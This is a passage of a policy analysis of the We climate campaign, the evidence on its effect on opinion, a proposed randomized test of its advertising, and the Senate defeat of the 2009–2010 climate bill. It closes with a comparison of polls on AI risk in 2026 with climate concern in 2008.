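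Other events at the time could also have moved public opinion. The country was in its worst recession since the 1930s. A Democrat became president, and Gallup suggests that people worry less about the environment when they trust the president to look after it. The bill's opponents were spending heavily on advertising. In November 2009 someone released climate scientists' private e-mails, and sceptics used them to accuse the scientists of manipulating data, which became known as Climategate. Then record snow fell on the East Coast, and even among the Alarmed, about a third told Leiserowitz and colleagues that the storms made them question whether warming was happening.

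Climategate can't have caused the drop that Pew measured in early October, because it came a month later. Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) reported that the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in warming was 13 points lower than in 2008, and Climategate may have contributed to that decline. Climategate probably did less to sway undecided people than the headlines suggested, because the Dismissive followed the story most closely.

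Concern also fell about problems that the We campaign did not address. According to Gallup's *In U.S., Many Environmental Issues at 20-Year-Low Concern* (2010), Americans worried less than a year earlier about all eight environmental problems on its list, including polluted drinking water. Something broader than climate advertising must have contributed to the decline.

Concern about global warming also fell in Europe. RealClearMarkets' *Fewer Americans, Europeans Fear Global Warming* (2011) gives Gallup's figures for people who saw warming as a serious threat to themselves. Between 2007–2008 and 2010, the share fell from 63 to 53 percent in the United States, from 69 to 57 percent in Britain and from 75 to 59 percent in France. France had no We campaign and no vote on cap and trade, so a fall of that size can happen without either. The slightly smaller American decline is weak evidence that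 the Alliance helped, because differences in the three countries' recessions, governments and newspapers could also account for a few points.

### Attempts to separate the causes

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, used statistics to try to explain why public concern rose and fell. Brulle is the sociologist who took his name off Nisbet's report on the campaign's finances. The researchers first had to build a continuous record of concern, because each polling organisation used its own questions and asked them only now and then. They used a method developed by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with the same question at other dates and then combines the changes into one index. Their index used 74 surveys, 14 questions and 84,086 respondents, and gave a figure for every quarter from 2002 to 2010.

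The index corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. According to Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), it stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and was below 45 again by the end of 2008. It rose briefly when the House debated its bill, then returned to its old level. Concern had therefore peaked more than six months before Gore launched the campaign and was already falling when the advertising began. Most of the earlier gain had gone before the campaign was a year old.

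The researchers then looked for factors that rose and fell with the index. They counted statements on climate change by members of Congress, votes and hearings, news stories, scientific publications and extreme weather events, and also tracked economic figures, war deaths and the price of oil. Signals from party leaders had the largest effect, followed by the economy. Extreme weather had no effect. News coverage mattered, but it mostly followed what politicians were doing.

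*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) concludes that most efforts by advocacy groups to inform the public had little effect, except for Gore's film, which raised concern strongly but briefly. The paper measured advocacy by counting articles in environmental and conservative magazines and mentions of the film in the New York Times. It did not measure the We campaign's advertisements, so it does not show whether they worked. A thirty-second prime-time television advertisement may work differently from an article in an environmental magazine whose readers already agree with it.

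The ranking of causes is also somewhat uncertain. The analysis covers only 36 quarters, in which many things changed together. When the researchers added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They left this variable out of their main results, citing statisticians who warn that including such a variable can hide real effects. That choice is defensible, but a result that depends on it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

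Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared states where a Republican had narrowly won the governor's race with states where one had narrowly lost, since chance plays a large part in such close results. A Republican win made Republican residents 11 to 16 points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats.

Researchers disagree about the recession's effect. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes* (2017) used polls from 2006 to 2014 and found that rising local unemployment made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans were changing the climate. The economists Kahn and Kotchen studied weekly Google searches from 2004 to early 2010 and also wrote of a "chilling effect of recession". Searches measure attention better than belief, but the campaign needed attention most.

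A study by the Yale climate opinion programme points the other way. It followed the same 1,043 people over time, so shifts in opinion could not be explained by different people answering the survey. According to a summary by NCEL, an organisation of state legislators interested in the environment, people whose local economy got worse did not become more sceptical or less supportive of climate policy. Their beliefs did shift in line with the environmental voting record of their own member of Congress.

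Following individuals is the better method, though with about a thousand people it could miss a small effect. Both kinds of study compare places that the recession hit hard with places that it hit less. But a national crisis may have made people think about money even in towns that were doing well, so the recession could have pushed climate change out of public debate without showing up much in these comparisons.

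### Experiments with later climate advertising

An advertiser can avoid these puzzles by showing an advertisement to some people and not to others. Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues reported a similar field experiment in 2021. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* describes how they showed online videos about climate change to conservative voters in two politically competitive districts for one month. They chose messages and speakers that fitted conservative values. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that they surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the videos ran. Republicans' understanding that warming is real, dangerous and caused by humans rose by several percentage points.

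*How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, published by the advertising software company Basis, describes a similar campaign. Pollsters surveyed a group that would see the advertisements and a randomly chosen group that would not, then surveyed both again at the end. Belief rose by 7 points among the Republicans the campaign targeted. Basis has a commercial reason to publish its successes, but the design is sound, because any news during the month should affect both groups. For example, if belief rose 4 points among those who saw the advertisements and fell 3 points among the others, the effect would be 7 points.

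These results are better than one would expect from the We campaign's history, and they suggest that the right messenger can still reach Republicans. But they come from people the advertisers had selected and reached online, whereas a television campaign pays for an audience that includes committed supporters and people who leave the room during the ads.

Goldberg and colleagues warn, in a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource, that shifting beliefs "does not always lead to changes in behaviors or policy support". Pew's 2009 figures allow a rough estimate of the most that an advertisement could raise policy support by changing beliefs. Of the people who thought humans were causing warming, 74 percent favoured limits on emissions, compared with 31 percent of those who saw no solid evidence of warming. If an advertisement moved 7 percent of its audience from the second group to the first,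 and they also adopted the first group's views on policy, support for limits would rise by 7 percent of 43 points, or about 3 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, since party loyalty accounts for much of the gap between the groups. By comparison, mentioning a cost of $15 a month lowered support by at least 15 points in the Yale and George Mason survey.

It is also unclear how long such gains last. A survey taken after a month of advertising can't show what people will think when Congress votes a year or two later. The attention Gore's film drew faded within about a year, even with an Oscar and a Nobel Prize to keep it in the news.

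### A test the Alliance could have run

The Alliance could have measured its effect by advertising in some places before others. Audience researchers divide the United States into 210 television markets, areas where homes receive the same local stations. The Alliance could have taken 200 of these markets and advertised on local stations in a randomly chosen 100 for two months. The other 100 would have received the advertisements afterwards, so the test would have delayed part of the campaign without cancelling any of it.

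Pollsters would have interviewed the same people in all 200 markets before and after the two months. Suppose that these were the percentages who called warming a very serious problem:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with advertisements | 44 | 42 | –2 |
| Markets without | 44 | 40 | –4 |

If concern about climate change had fallen nationally, but by two points less where people saw the advertisements, the campaign would have been working. A national poll would have shown only the decline, and critics would have called the campaign a failure.

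Detecting a difference of two points takes a lot of interviews. The usual standard is to accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and to have an 80 percent chance of seeing one that is. In the standard formula, those two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,700

or about 19,400 in total. The middle bracket reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary when about 45 percent of people say yes. Because the effect is squared at the end, detecting a one-point difference would take four times as many people.

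This formula is for a single round of interviews. Interviewing the same people twice removes lasting differences between cities, such as Boston and Tulsa, from the comparison. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, changes in people's answers vary as much as answers from a single round, so the total stays at 19,400. A higher correlation would reduce the total.

The formula also assumes that people's opinions change independently, but people in the same market share local news, and a factory closure can shift them all together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m – 1) × r, where m is the number of people interviewed in each market and r is the share of the variation in opinion changes that comes from differences between markets. If r is 0.002 and m is 120, the multiplier is about 1.24, which raises the sample to 24,000, or 120 people in each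 of 200 markets.

The value of r is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. If r were 0.01, the same test would need more than 600,000 people, because extra interviews in each market can't make up for having too few markets. A small pilot would have given the Alliance a better estimate. The Alliance could also have matched similar markets in pairs and picked one at random from each pair, which would have reduced the effect of local differences.

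If a quarter of the people could not be reached a second time, the Alliance would have had to interview 32,000 people in the first round to reach 24,000 in the second, for 56,000 interviews in all. At an assumed $40 each, the interviews would have cost about $2.2 million, or 3 percent of what the Alliance and its affiliate spent in 2008.

The Alliance could have used the result to calculate its cost per person persuaded. Its $34 million of advertising in 2009 would have cost about $7 for each adult it moved if the effect was two percentage points, and about $30 if it was half a point. The Alliance could also have asked people to name their most important issues, and counted sign-ups and calls to Congress from each market. Those counts would have been more useful than the opinion figures, because the campaign's theory depended on people acting.

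A test in randomly chosen markets would have measured how the advertisements affected the people who saw them, but it would have missed any reaction the campaign provoked among its opponents. The coal lobby used Gore's announced budget to raise money, and Republican leaders attacked the bill on national television. Both affected viewers in all 200 markets alike, so comparing markets would not have revealed their effect.

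## The Senate defeat and what the campaign could have changed

The climate bill passed the House by seven votes in June 2009, and thirteen months later the Senate's leaders gave up without holding a vote. In between, the only Republican senator helping to write the Senate's version withdrew, and the Alliance almost stopped advertising. People who took part variously blame the recession, President Obama, the Republican Party, the energy companies or the bill itself. A campaign could have influenced only some of these.

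### The House vote and the reaction

The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Skocpol gives the date as June 29, but that seems to be a slip, since Bartosiewicz and Miley give the 26th, as does the journalist Ryan Lizza. Obama had telephoned undecided members for days. During the White House picnic on the eve of the vote, he asked them individually in the Oval Office for their support.

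Even so, several Democrats broke their promises to vote yes. Lizza's *New Yorker* article on the bill's defeat describes one of them, Ciro Rodriguez of Texas, quickly voting no and sprinting out of the chamber as a colleague chased him. Proegler soon forwarded the article to colleagues at BP (*New Yorker & Green Wire*, 2010).

When the result came, Republicans on the floor shouted "B-T-U". They meant an energy tax, named after a unit of heat, that House Democrats had voted for in 1993. The Senate dropped the tax, and the Democrats lost the House a year later.

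The environmental groups went home to celebrate over the July 4 weekend. The House Republicans' campaign committee began running ads against swing-district Democrats who had voted yes. An organiser at the Sierra Club told Bartosiewicz and Miley that opponents dominated the public discussion for a couple of months.

The Tea Party began in February 2009, after the television commentator Rick Santelli attacked the government's plan to help people struggling with their mortgages, and it grew to about 900 local groups. Skocpol had studied the movement with Vanessa Williamson, interviewing its members and attending their meetings. She says it pressed Republican politicians from two directions. Local activists voted in Republican primaries and wealthy groups such as Americans for Prosperity helped fund the conservative cause, so a Republican who compromised with Obama could expect opposition from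 both.

### Three senators try to build a majority

California, New York and Massachusetts had 67 House members who supported cap and trade, but only six senators. The bill also had no powerful sponsor in the Senate to match Waxman and Pelosi. Chris Miller, who advised the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, on energy, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that "the enviros didn't have a Senate strategy".

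Supporters of a Senate climate bill had been counting on John McCain. He had sponsored climate bills with Joe Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, and by January 2009 the two had almost finished another. Then J.D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host, began talking about challenging McCain in the Arizona primary. By the end of February McCain was backing away. He asked to announce principles instead of a bill, then withdrew from that too. When the House passed its climate bill, he called it a "1400 page monstrosity".

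Barbara Boxer, a liberal Democrat from California, took the official bill through her committee. It required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020, compared with 17 percent in the House bill. The committee's Republicans boycotted the vote, and the bill passed the committee on November 5 by 11 votes to 1. Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana, which has large coal deposits, cast the only vote against it.

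By then John Kerry, a Democrat, had started new talks with Lieberman and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. Graham would accept a cap on emissions in return for more offshore drilling and help for nuclear power. The day after he and Kerry announced their partnership in the New York Times, people at a public meeting in Greenville called him a traitor. He warned his partners to get as far as they could before Fox News noticed that the talks were serious.

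The three senators tried to win over other Republicans one at a time and got nowhere. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which even Graham opposed. Olympia Snowe of Maine made new demands at every meeting without promising her vote. So in early 2010 the senators turned to the industries that Republicans listened to, hoping that satisfied companies would bring the politicians with them. Lizza describes these deals:

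| Interest | What the senators offered | What they expected in return |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | An end to the EPA's power to regulate carbon under the Clean Air Act, in language the Chamber helped to write | No opposition to the bill |
| Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips | Permits at a stable price, outside the trading market | About six weeks without advertising or lobbying from the American Petroleum Institute |
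| Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities | $1 billion more in free permits, and a start in 2015 instead of 2012 | A "very supportive statement" |
| T. Boone Pickens, an oil and gas billionaire | Tax breaks for vehicles that run on natural gas | A public endorsement |

Meanwhile the White House gave away three things that the senators had planned to trade for Republican votes. In February Obama's budget offered $54.5 billion in loan guarantees for nuclear power. The EPA then promised to put off regulating carbon until 2011, and on March 31 Obama opened large areas of ocean to drilling without consulting the senators.

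On April 15 Fox News, citing administration officials, reported that the White House opposed a petrol tax proposed by Graham. The idea had come from the oil companies, Lieberman had introduced it to the talks, and the senators had already dropped it. Newt Gingrich, who had appeared with Pelosi in an Alliance ad two years earlier, ran a group called American Solutions that began urging South Carolinians to call Graham about his "gas tax bill".

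Five days after the Fox report, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven men. Then Reid announced that immigration would come before climate, although no immigration bill existed. Graham left the talks on April 24, two days before the planned launch. He gave immigration as his reason, but neither Skocpol nor Lizza believes him. Skocpol thinks he feared his party's right wing. Lizza reports that Graham had asked Reid for a statement supporting the deal with the oil refiners, so he would not have to defend it alone, and that Reid offered only to review the deal. The two explanations are compatible, since Graham needed protection from attacks from the right.

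Some environmentalists hoped the oil spill would revive the bill. Instead, Kerry and Lieberman had to defend a large expansion of offshore drilling while newspapers printed photographs of oil-covered birds. They cut the bill back to cover only electric utilities, and Kerry offered the utilities a weaker target. Reid gave up in July. According to PBS (2010), he did not have the votes for even a much smaller bill responding to the spill.

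### What the Alliance did

The Alliance spent $18.8 million on advertising, more than half of its total for 2009, while the House was drafting its bill. In 2010 its advertising budget fell to less than $2 million, according to figures that Bartosiewicz and Miley took from tax filings and *Advertising Age*. The Alliance therefore advertised most while the bill was in the House, where it needed a simple majority, and least when it needed 60 votes in the Senate. It had hired more field staff for the Senate effort, and Clean Energy Works, the coalition of environmental groups, had taken over much of the television campaign.

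The Alliance probably had little choice, because its income had collapsed in 2009. But a donor who expected $100 million a year of pressure on Congress would have seen almost no Alliance advertising on the air when Graham was deciding whether to stay.

### Counting to sixty

Climate bills had never come close to 60 votes in the Senate. McCain and Lieberman's first attempt got 43 votes in 2003, and their second got 38 in 2005. A motion to end debate on another bill got 48 in 2008, and its supporters claimed that six absent senators would have voted for it.

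In October 2009, E&E Daily, a trade publication on energy and environmental policy, sorted all 100 senators by how they were likely to vote. Grist published most of the names, which produce this count:

| Position | Democrats and allies | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | 0 |
| Probably yes | 10 | 2 |
| Undecided | 17 | 7 |
| Probably no | 2 | 9 |
| No | 0 | 22 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

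Nineteen Democrats were undecided or leaning against the bill. Nearly all came from states with coal mines, oil wells or many coal-fired power stations. When Lieberman visited Evan Bayh of Indiana, Bayh kept holding up a map showing how much of each state's electricity came from coal. In Indiana it was 94 percent. Maria Cantwell of Washington was an exception, because she objected mainly to letting Wall Street trade the permits.

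The bill had 43 likely votes, including two Republicans from Maine, Snowe and Susan Collins. If all 17 undecided Democrats had agreed, it would have had exactly the 60 votes needed to end debate. But Grist expected only 56 or 57 Democrats to vote to end debate, in which case three or four Republicans would have had to join them. After Scott Brown won the Massachusetts seat in January 2010, even winning every undecided Democrat would have left the bill at 59 votes.

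The Senate's procedure offered some hope. The New Republic's *Tallying Up The Climate Bill Fence-Sitters* pointed out that the bill needed 60 votes to end debate but only 50 to pass, so a Democrat from a coal state could vote to end debate and still vote against the bill. Sherrod Brown of Ohio had already said he would not filibuster. But opponents could attack a vote to end debate almost as easily as a vote for the bill.

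Other counts were similar. Mother Jones' *What the Climate Bill Fence-Sitters Want* (2009) counted 35 senators as likely supporters, 36 as maybes and 29 as firm opponents. The statistician Nate Silver built a model in which only 52 senators were more likely than not to vote yes, according to The New Republic's *Are There 60 Votes In The Senate For A Climate Bill?*. He thought 62 to 66 votes might be available after further compromises.

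Senate support did not grow during the campaign. E&E listed 35 firm yes votes in July 2009, in an analysis reproduced in Global Warming is Real's *The "60 Vote Climb"* (2009), but only 31 in October. In March 2010 it counted about 41 yes votes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At White House*. That figure probably includes the senators E&E had called "probably yes", who had brought the October total to 43. One of the two votes lost since October was the Massachusetts seat. *At White House* also quotes an analyst who thought 58 senators might support the new bill, so observers could still reasonably disagree about its chances.

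Senators had good reason to hide their intentions, because an undecided senator could ask for something in return for support. When George LeMieux, a Republican from Florida, told Graham he was interested in joining the effort, Graham advised him, "You can't come that easy." A published count may therefore understate support. It may also overstate it, since Snowe showed interest for months and never committed.

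### The recession

*Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death* (Weiss, 2010) names the recession, united Republican opposition and energy industry money as the real causes of the defeat. Weiss worked for the Center for American Progress, which had lobbied for the bill. He found that since 1970 Congress had passed no major environmental protection law in a year when unemployment averaged above 7.7 percent. Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009 and was higher in 2010.

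This comparison is weaker than it looks, because unemployment exceeded 7.7 percent in only three years between 1970 and 2008. Two of those years were 1982 and 1983, when Ronald Reagan was trying to weaken environmental rules, so Congress might have passed nothing then even with a healthy economy.

Judith Layzer, a political scientist at MIT, called her study of the period *Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda*. Skocpol relies on Layzer's account of events but doubts that the recession was decisive, since the House passed the climate bill and Congress passed health reform in the same bad economy. The comparison shows that large reforms can pass in a recession, but the recession may still have hurt the climate legislation, which would have raised energy bills when people were losing their jobs.

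The campaign could have helped senators answer voters who were worried about money during the recession. The bills' sponsors knew of this worry, and none of the bills had "climate change" in its title (National Geographic, 2010). In March 2009 the White House advised environmental groups to talk about jobs and the economy, not the climate. Clean Energy Works then claimed that a climate law would create 1.9 million jobs, a figure its communications director later described as "cobbled together from a number of reports". A yearly cheque to voters would have been a more believable answer, but the campaign could not promise one under a bill that gave most of the permits to companies.

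### Obama's priorities

Many environmentalists believe that Obama lost the climate bill by putting health care first. In his first week in office, he told his advisers that he wanted health reform, and they hardly discussed climate. Carol Browner, who coordinated climate policy for the White House, had three aides working directly for her. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, made clear that the White House would not put much effort into a bill without 60 votes. When environmental leaders asked him for help, he told them to find him some Republicans.

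Skocpol thinks this explanation overestimates what a president can do. Obama tended to get involved when a bill was close to a majority in Congress, and he had rounded up votes for the House climate bill months before he did so for health reform. She finds it implausible that he could have persuaded Republican senators when Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, who had worked with them for years, could not.

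She is probably right that a speech or more telephone calls would not have won over the missing Republicans, and Obama might not have been able to get 60 votes at all. But Lizza's evidence shows that his administration made the job harder by giving away the senators' bargaining chips and embarrassing the one Republican who was taking part.

Public opinion may have mattered here, because a president has less reason to risk his popularity on an issue that few voters consider urgent. In January 2010 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rank 21 issues, and climate change came last. If the Alliance had raised it into the top three, Emanuel would have had trouble ignoring it. But health care also had only lukewarm support in the polls, and Obama pursued it anyway because he wanted it to be his legacy.

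### The Republican Party's move to the right

By 2009 Republican senators had stronger reasons to oppose a climate bill than when McCain first sponsored one. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted the party to oppose all of Obama's main proposals. Weiss cites Congressional Quarterly's finding that in 2010 a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 79 percent of Senate votes, the highest share since the magazine began counting in 1953. On those votes, Republicans sided with their party 90 percent of the time.

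Skocpol traces the change back much further. She cites a study that found that 130 of 141 books sceptical of environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, had links to conservative think tanks. She also uses political scientist Frederick Mayer's analysis of television reports about the climate. Fox News carried 39 in 2006 and 190 in 2007. In February 2007, when the United Nations published a major climate report and Gore's film won an Oscar, Fox switched from describing the science to calling it a hoax. More Republicans doubted the science by 2008. The timing fits Skocpol's view that conservative media encouraged the change, but Fox may also have been responding to what its viewers already wanted to hear.

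She argues that the Tea Party then enforced the party line by defeating Republicans in primaries. Some of her examples came too late to explain the Republican retreat, though they could have frightened other Republicans later. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in May 2010, after Graham had left the talks, and Mike Castle of Delaware lost in September, after Reid had given up. Hayworth's challenge to McCain is much better evidence because it came in early 2009. LeMieux's case is also much better evidence. He owed his seat to Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, who was running against the Tea Party's Marco Rubio. In December 2009 LeMieux told the three senators that he could not support the bill publicly but that his heart was with them.

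McCain's voting record is less clear evidence than Skocpol suggests. His score from the League of Conservation Voters fell below those of Republican leaders between 2007 and 2009, which she takes as a sign that he was already abandoning the cause. But the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment, and McCain spent much of 2007 and 2008 campaigning for president.

Of the five explanations, this one fits the count best. The recession and Obama's choices affected both parties, but nearly all the Republicans who had once supported climate bills, or seemed open to one, moved in the same direction. The explanation also shows why Reid could not pass even the small bill on the oil spill. More advertising to the general public would have done little to change this, because these senators feared Republican primary voters.

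One group did try to protect a Republican from those voters. At Krupp's suggestion, wealthy New Yorkers gave to South Carolina Conservatives for Energy Independence, which ran advertisements praising Graham in his home state. Graham did not face re-election until 2014, so he had more freedom than McCain. He stayed in the talks for more than six months and finally left after his Democratic partners in the White House and Senate failed to defend him. One case isn't enough to tell whether the advertisements helped, but supporting a senator in his home state is a more sensible use of money than asking the whole country to demand action.

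### Opponents' money

Electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent more than $500 million on lobbying between January 2009 and June 2010, according to Weiss. He says they spent it mainly to weaken or defeat energy legislation. But he also notes that the utilities' trade association supported the House bill, so some of the money must have gone toward supporting it. The oil industry's campaign contributions more clearly favored one side, with about 70 percent of the money it gave to the two parties going to Republicans.

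The senators' deals provide a partial test of whether industry money was the main obstacle. By late April 2010 the Chamber had promised not to oppose the bill, the utilities were ready to praise it, and the three oil companies had agreed to terms. If Republicans had been acting mainly on behalf of these industries, some should have become easier to persuade, but none did. The test is only partial because Graham left before the bill's launch and the promised truce was never fully tried. Industry money may also have had its effect years earlier, by funding the think tanks and candidates that had made the party more hostile.

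A fully funded Alliance could have answered more of the industry's advertisements, but it could not have matched the threat of a primary challenge, because charities may not spend money on elections. Bill McKibben, replying to Skocpol in Grist, wrote that environmental lobbyists were "walking naked into the offices of senators" who knew the lobbyists could neither punish nor reward anyone. He thinks a real grassroots movement might have changed that. Gore also told Lizza that nobody could pass a significant law without first getting permission from the largest companies it affected.

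### A bill too complicated to defend

The final House bill ran to more than 1,400 pages, compared with 58 for McCain and Lieberman's 2003 bill. In a Rasmussen poll from May 2009, only 24 percent of Americans knew that cap and trade had to do with the environment, so supporters were asking people to defend a policy that most of them could not explain.

The simpler "cap and dividend" bill from Cantwell and Collins should have done better if complexity was the main problem. It was short and had a Republican sponsor, and in one poll 71 percent of Republicans liked the idea of returning the money to citizens. Yet it attracted no broad coalition. It never got a fair test, because Kerry, Graham and Lieberman thought it was unworkable and a distraction and spent months trying to kill it. But McCain and Lieberman's bill was also short, and it lost in 2003, when the opposition was weaker.

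Much of the bill's complexity came from exemptions added to win votes. Each one satisfied a company or a member of Congress but made the bill harder to explain. Better advertisements could have taught more people what cap and trade was, perhaps by starting before opponents named it "cap and tax", but they could not have given a viewer in Ohio a simple reason to support a bill whose main benefits went to companies and to people in the future.

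### Could a different campaign have reached sixty votes?

Three separate claims are easily confused: that the campaign did not change public opinion, that public opinion did not change senators' votes, and that no campaign could have won 60 votes.

Concern about climate change fell while the advertisements ran, but the Alliance never compared people who saw them with people who did not, so nobody can establish that the campaign failed to move opinion.

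National opinion failed to move senators. Half of Americans told Pew in October 2009 that they supported limits on emissions, but the number of senators in favour did not rise. The undecided senators talked about local interests. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas wanted protection for an oil refiner in her state, and Debbie Stabenow of Michigan wanted the Department of Agriculture to have a say in payments to farmers. An industry source told E&E that "no amount of National Wildlife Federation polling" would help Lincoln in the Mississippi delta. But the opinions of Republican primary voters moved McCain and LeMieux very quickly, because both men could see how those voters might end a career.

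The claim that no campaign could have reached 60 is the hardest to judge. Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) reads Lizza's story as proof that "only a miracle" could have got the bill through the Senate. Grist (2010) likewise blames the Senate, not the environmental movement. But Kerry told the White House on April 20 that five Republicans were ready to vote yes: Graham, Collins, Snowe, Brown and LeMieux. With those five, he could have lost four of the 59 Democrats. E&E had listed two Democrats as probable opponents, and Grist thought Lincoln and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota would be the hardest of the rest to win. Even without those four, the bill would have reached 60 if everyone else had voted yes.

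However, four of Kerry's five Republicans had not committed to the bill. Collins continued to back her own bill, and LeMieux had said he could not support Kerry's in public. Snowe later refused to let Kerry tell reporters that she was even willing to discuss a weaker version.

A rough calculation shows how much a campaign would have had to accomplish. Take E&E's October 2009 count, assume that the 43 likely supporters vote yes, and suppose that each of the 24 undecided senators makes up their mind independently:

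| Votes required | Undecided senators needed | Chance if each is 50 percent likely to vote yes | Chance if each is 70 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17 of 24 | 3 percent | 56 percent |
| 51 | 8 of 24 | 97 percent | More than 99 percent |

A campaign that made every undecided senator substantially more likely to vote yes could have turned a hopeless bill into one likely to pass. After Brown's victory the bill needed 18 of the 24, which lowers its chance of passing from 56 percent to 39 percent. The percentages for individual senators are only illustrations. Senators also watch each other, and if they tended to vote the same way, the results at 50 percent would be less extreme. But lowering the threshold to 51 votes would have helped more than any plausible amount of persuasion.

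The Democrats might have done that through a budget procedure called reconciliation. Bartosiewicz and Miley, citing Eric Pooley's book *The Climate War*, report that in March 2009 Reid told Krupp and Jim Rogers, the head of Duke Energy, that he might use it for the climate bill, and that they talked him out of it. Kent Conrad, the Democratic chair of the Senate Budget Committee, also opposed the idea, and more than two dozen Democrats soon voted to rule it out, so it might have failed even without Krupp and Rogers's objections. Still, a campaign that had studied the vote count in early 2009 might have focused on changing those Democrats' minds.

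The campaign could also have concentrated on fewer states. The 24 undecided senators came from only 16 states, and ten of them represented Montana, Alaska, North Dakota, West Virginia and Arkansas. Those five states had about seven million people, a little over 2 percent of the US population. If the Alliance had spread its $34 million of advertising in 2009 evenly by population, about $800,000 would have gone to them. Even a modest campaign could have spent ten times as much there. But these states were also among those with the most to lose from a carbon price, and advertising could not change that. Local organisations with several years to find farmers, unions and companies that would gain from the bill might have achieved more than advertising.

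More money for the campaign the Alliance ran would probably not have changed the result. It would have bought more national advertising, but the missing votes belonged to Democrats with local industries to protect and Republicans afraid of their own primary voters. An early campaign in the right states might have held most of the undecided Democrats, but the bill would still have needed several Republicans when their party was punishing cooperation. Winning them seems unlikely but not impossible, given how close Graham came to launching the bill.

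### What the effort left behind

The Alliance kept its list of supporters and its trained volunteers after the defeat, but they are hard to connect with any later climate law. The large climate law Congress passed in 2022 relied on subsidies instead of a cap and went through reconciliation without a Republican vote, so it followed almost none of the 2009 plan. McKibben wrote in early 2013 that grassroots activism had revived, with movements on 210 campuses to make universities sell their fossil fuel shares. He dates this revival to the years after the defeat and does not credit the campaign with it.

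The defeat preserved the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases, which environmentalists wanted and the three senators had agreed to give up. The Republicans who won the House in November 2010 soon tried to remove that authority.

Skocpol argues that the wider push for cap and trade strengthened its opponents by giving conservative groups a target that could unite wealthy donors with local activists. Republicans suffered politically for any connection with it. Fred Upton of Michigan, who had called climate change a serious problem, withdrew those statements to stay in line for the chairmanship of the House energy committee. Many new House members had signed pledges against cap and trade. A 2012 Pew study found that since 1987 the parties had moved further apart on the environment than on any other set of issues it tracked.

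The climate bill probably helped the Tea Party recruit and raise money, but the movement started in response to mortgage relief and was also fighting health reform. Skocpol herself says that environmental issues were not a high priority for most voters in November 2010, and she attributes the Democrats' losses partly to the slow recovery and low turnout among young people. Coverage on Fox News turned hostile in February 2007, more than a year before the We campaign began. If Gore's side provoked that reaction, the film is a more likely cause than the Alliance's advertisements, which still promoted cooperation between the two parties in spring 2008.

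## How AI risk in 2026 compares with climate change in 2008

Americans in 2026 are at least as worried about AI as they were about climate change when Gore launched his campaign, though in both cases they cared more about other problems. The politics are less similar. Republican and Democratic voters disagree less about AI than they did about climate change, and part of the industry is paying for a campaign to regulate it. But the president opposes slowing AI down, whereas Obama wanted a climate law. Pollsters have asked different questions about the two subjects, so comparing the results is partly a matter of judgement.

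### Concern and priority

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults about AI. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

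Answers to such questions depend on the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited participants. All five found more people negative than positive about AI. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe in such a risk, which slightly overstates the result, because people may tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" about the end of humanity even if they had never thought about it before.

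EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects polls from the weeks before the congressional elections of November 3. The table sets some of these figures beside Gallup's and Pew's results on climate change:

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 66 percent worried a great deal or a fair amount (March 2008) | 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned about human survival (September 2026) |
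| Support for rules that have a cost | 50 percent, even if energy prices rose (October 2009) | 86 percent, even if development slowed (September 2026) |
| Priority | 35 percent wanted it to be a top priority for Washington (2008) | 35 percent named it among the most important issues for their vote (October 2026) |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 34 points on whether the earth was warming (April 2008) | 22 points on whether AI was developing too fast (September 2026) |

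The 35 percent for AI comes from a question that let people choose several issues. In the same poll, 85 percent chose the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran. AI does worse when people can name only one issue. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, without offering a list. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, and fewer than 4 percent named AI.

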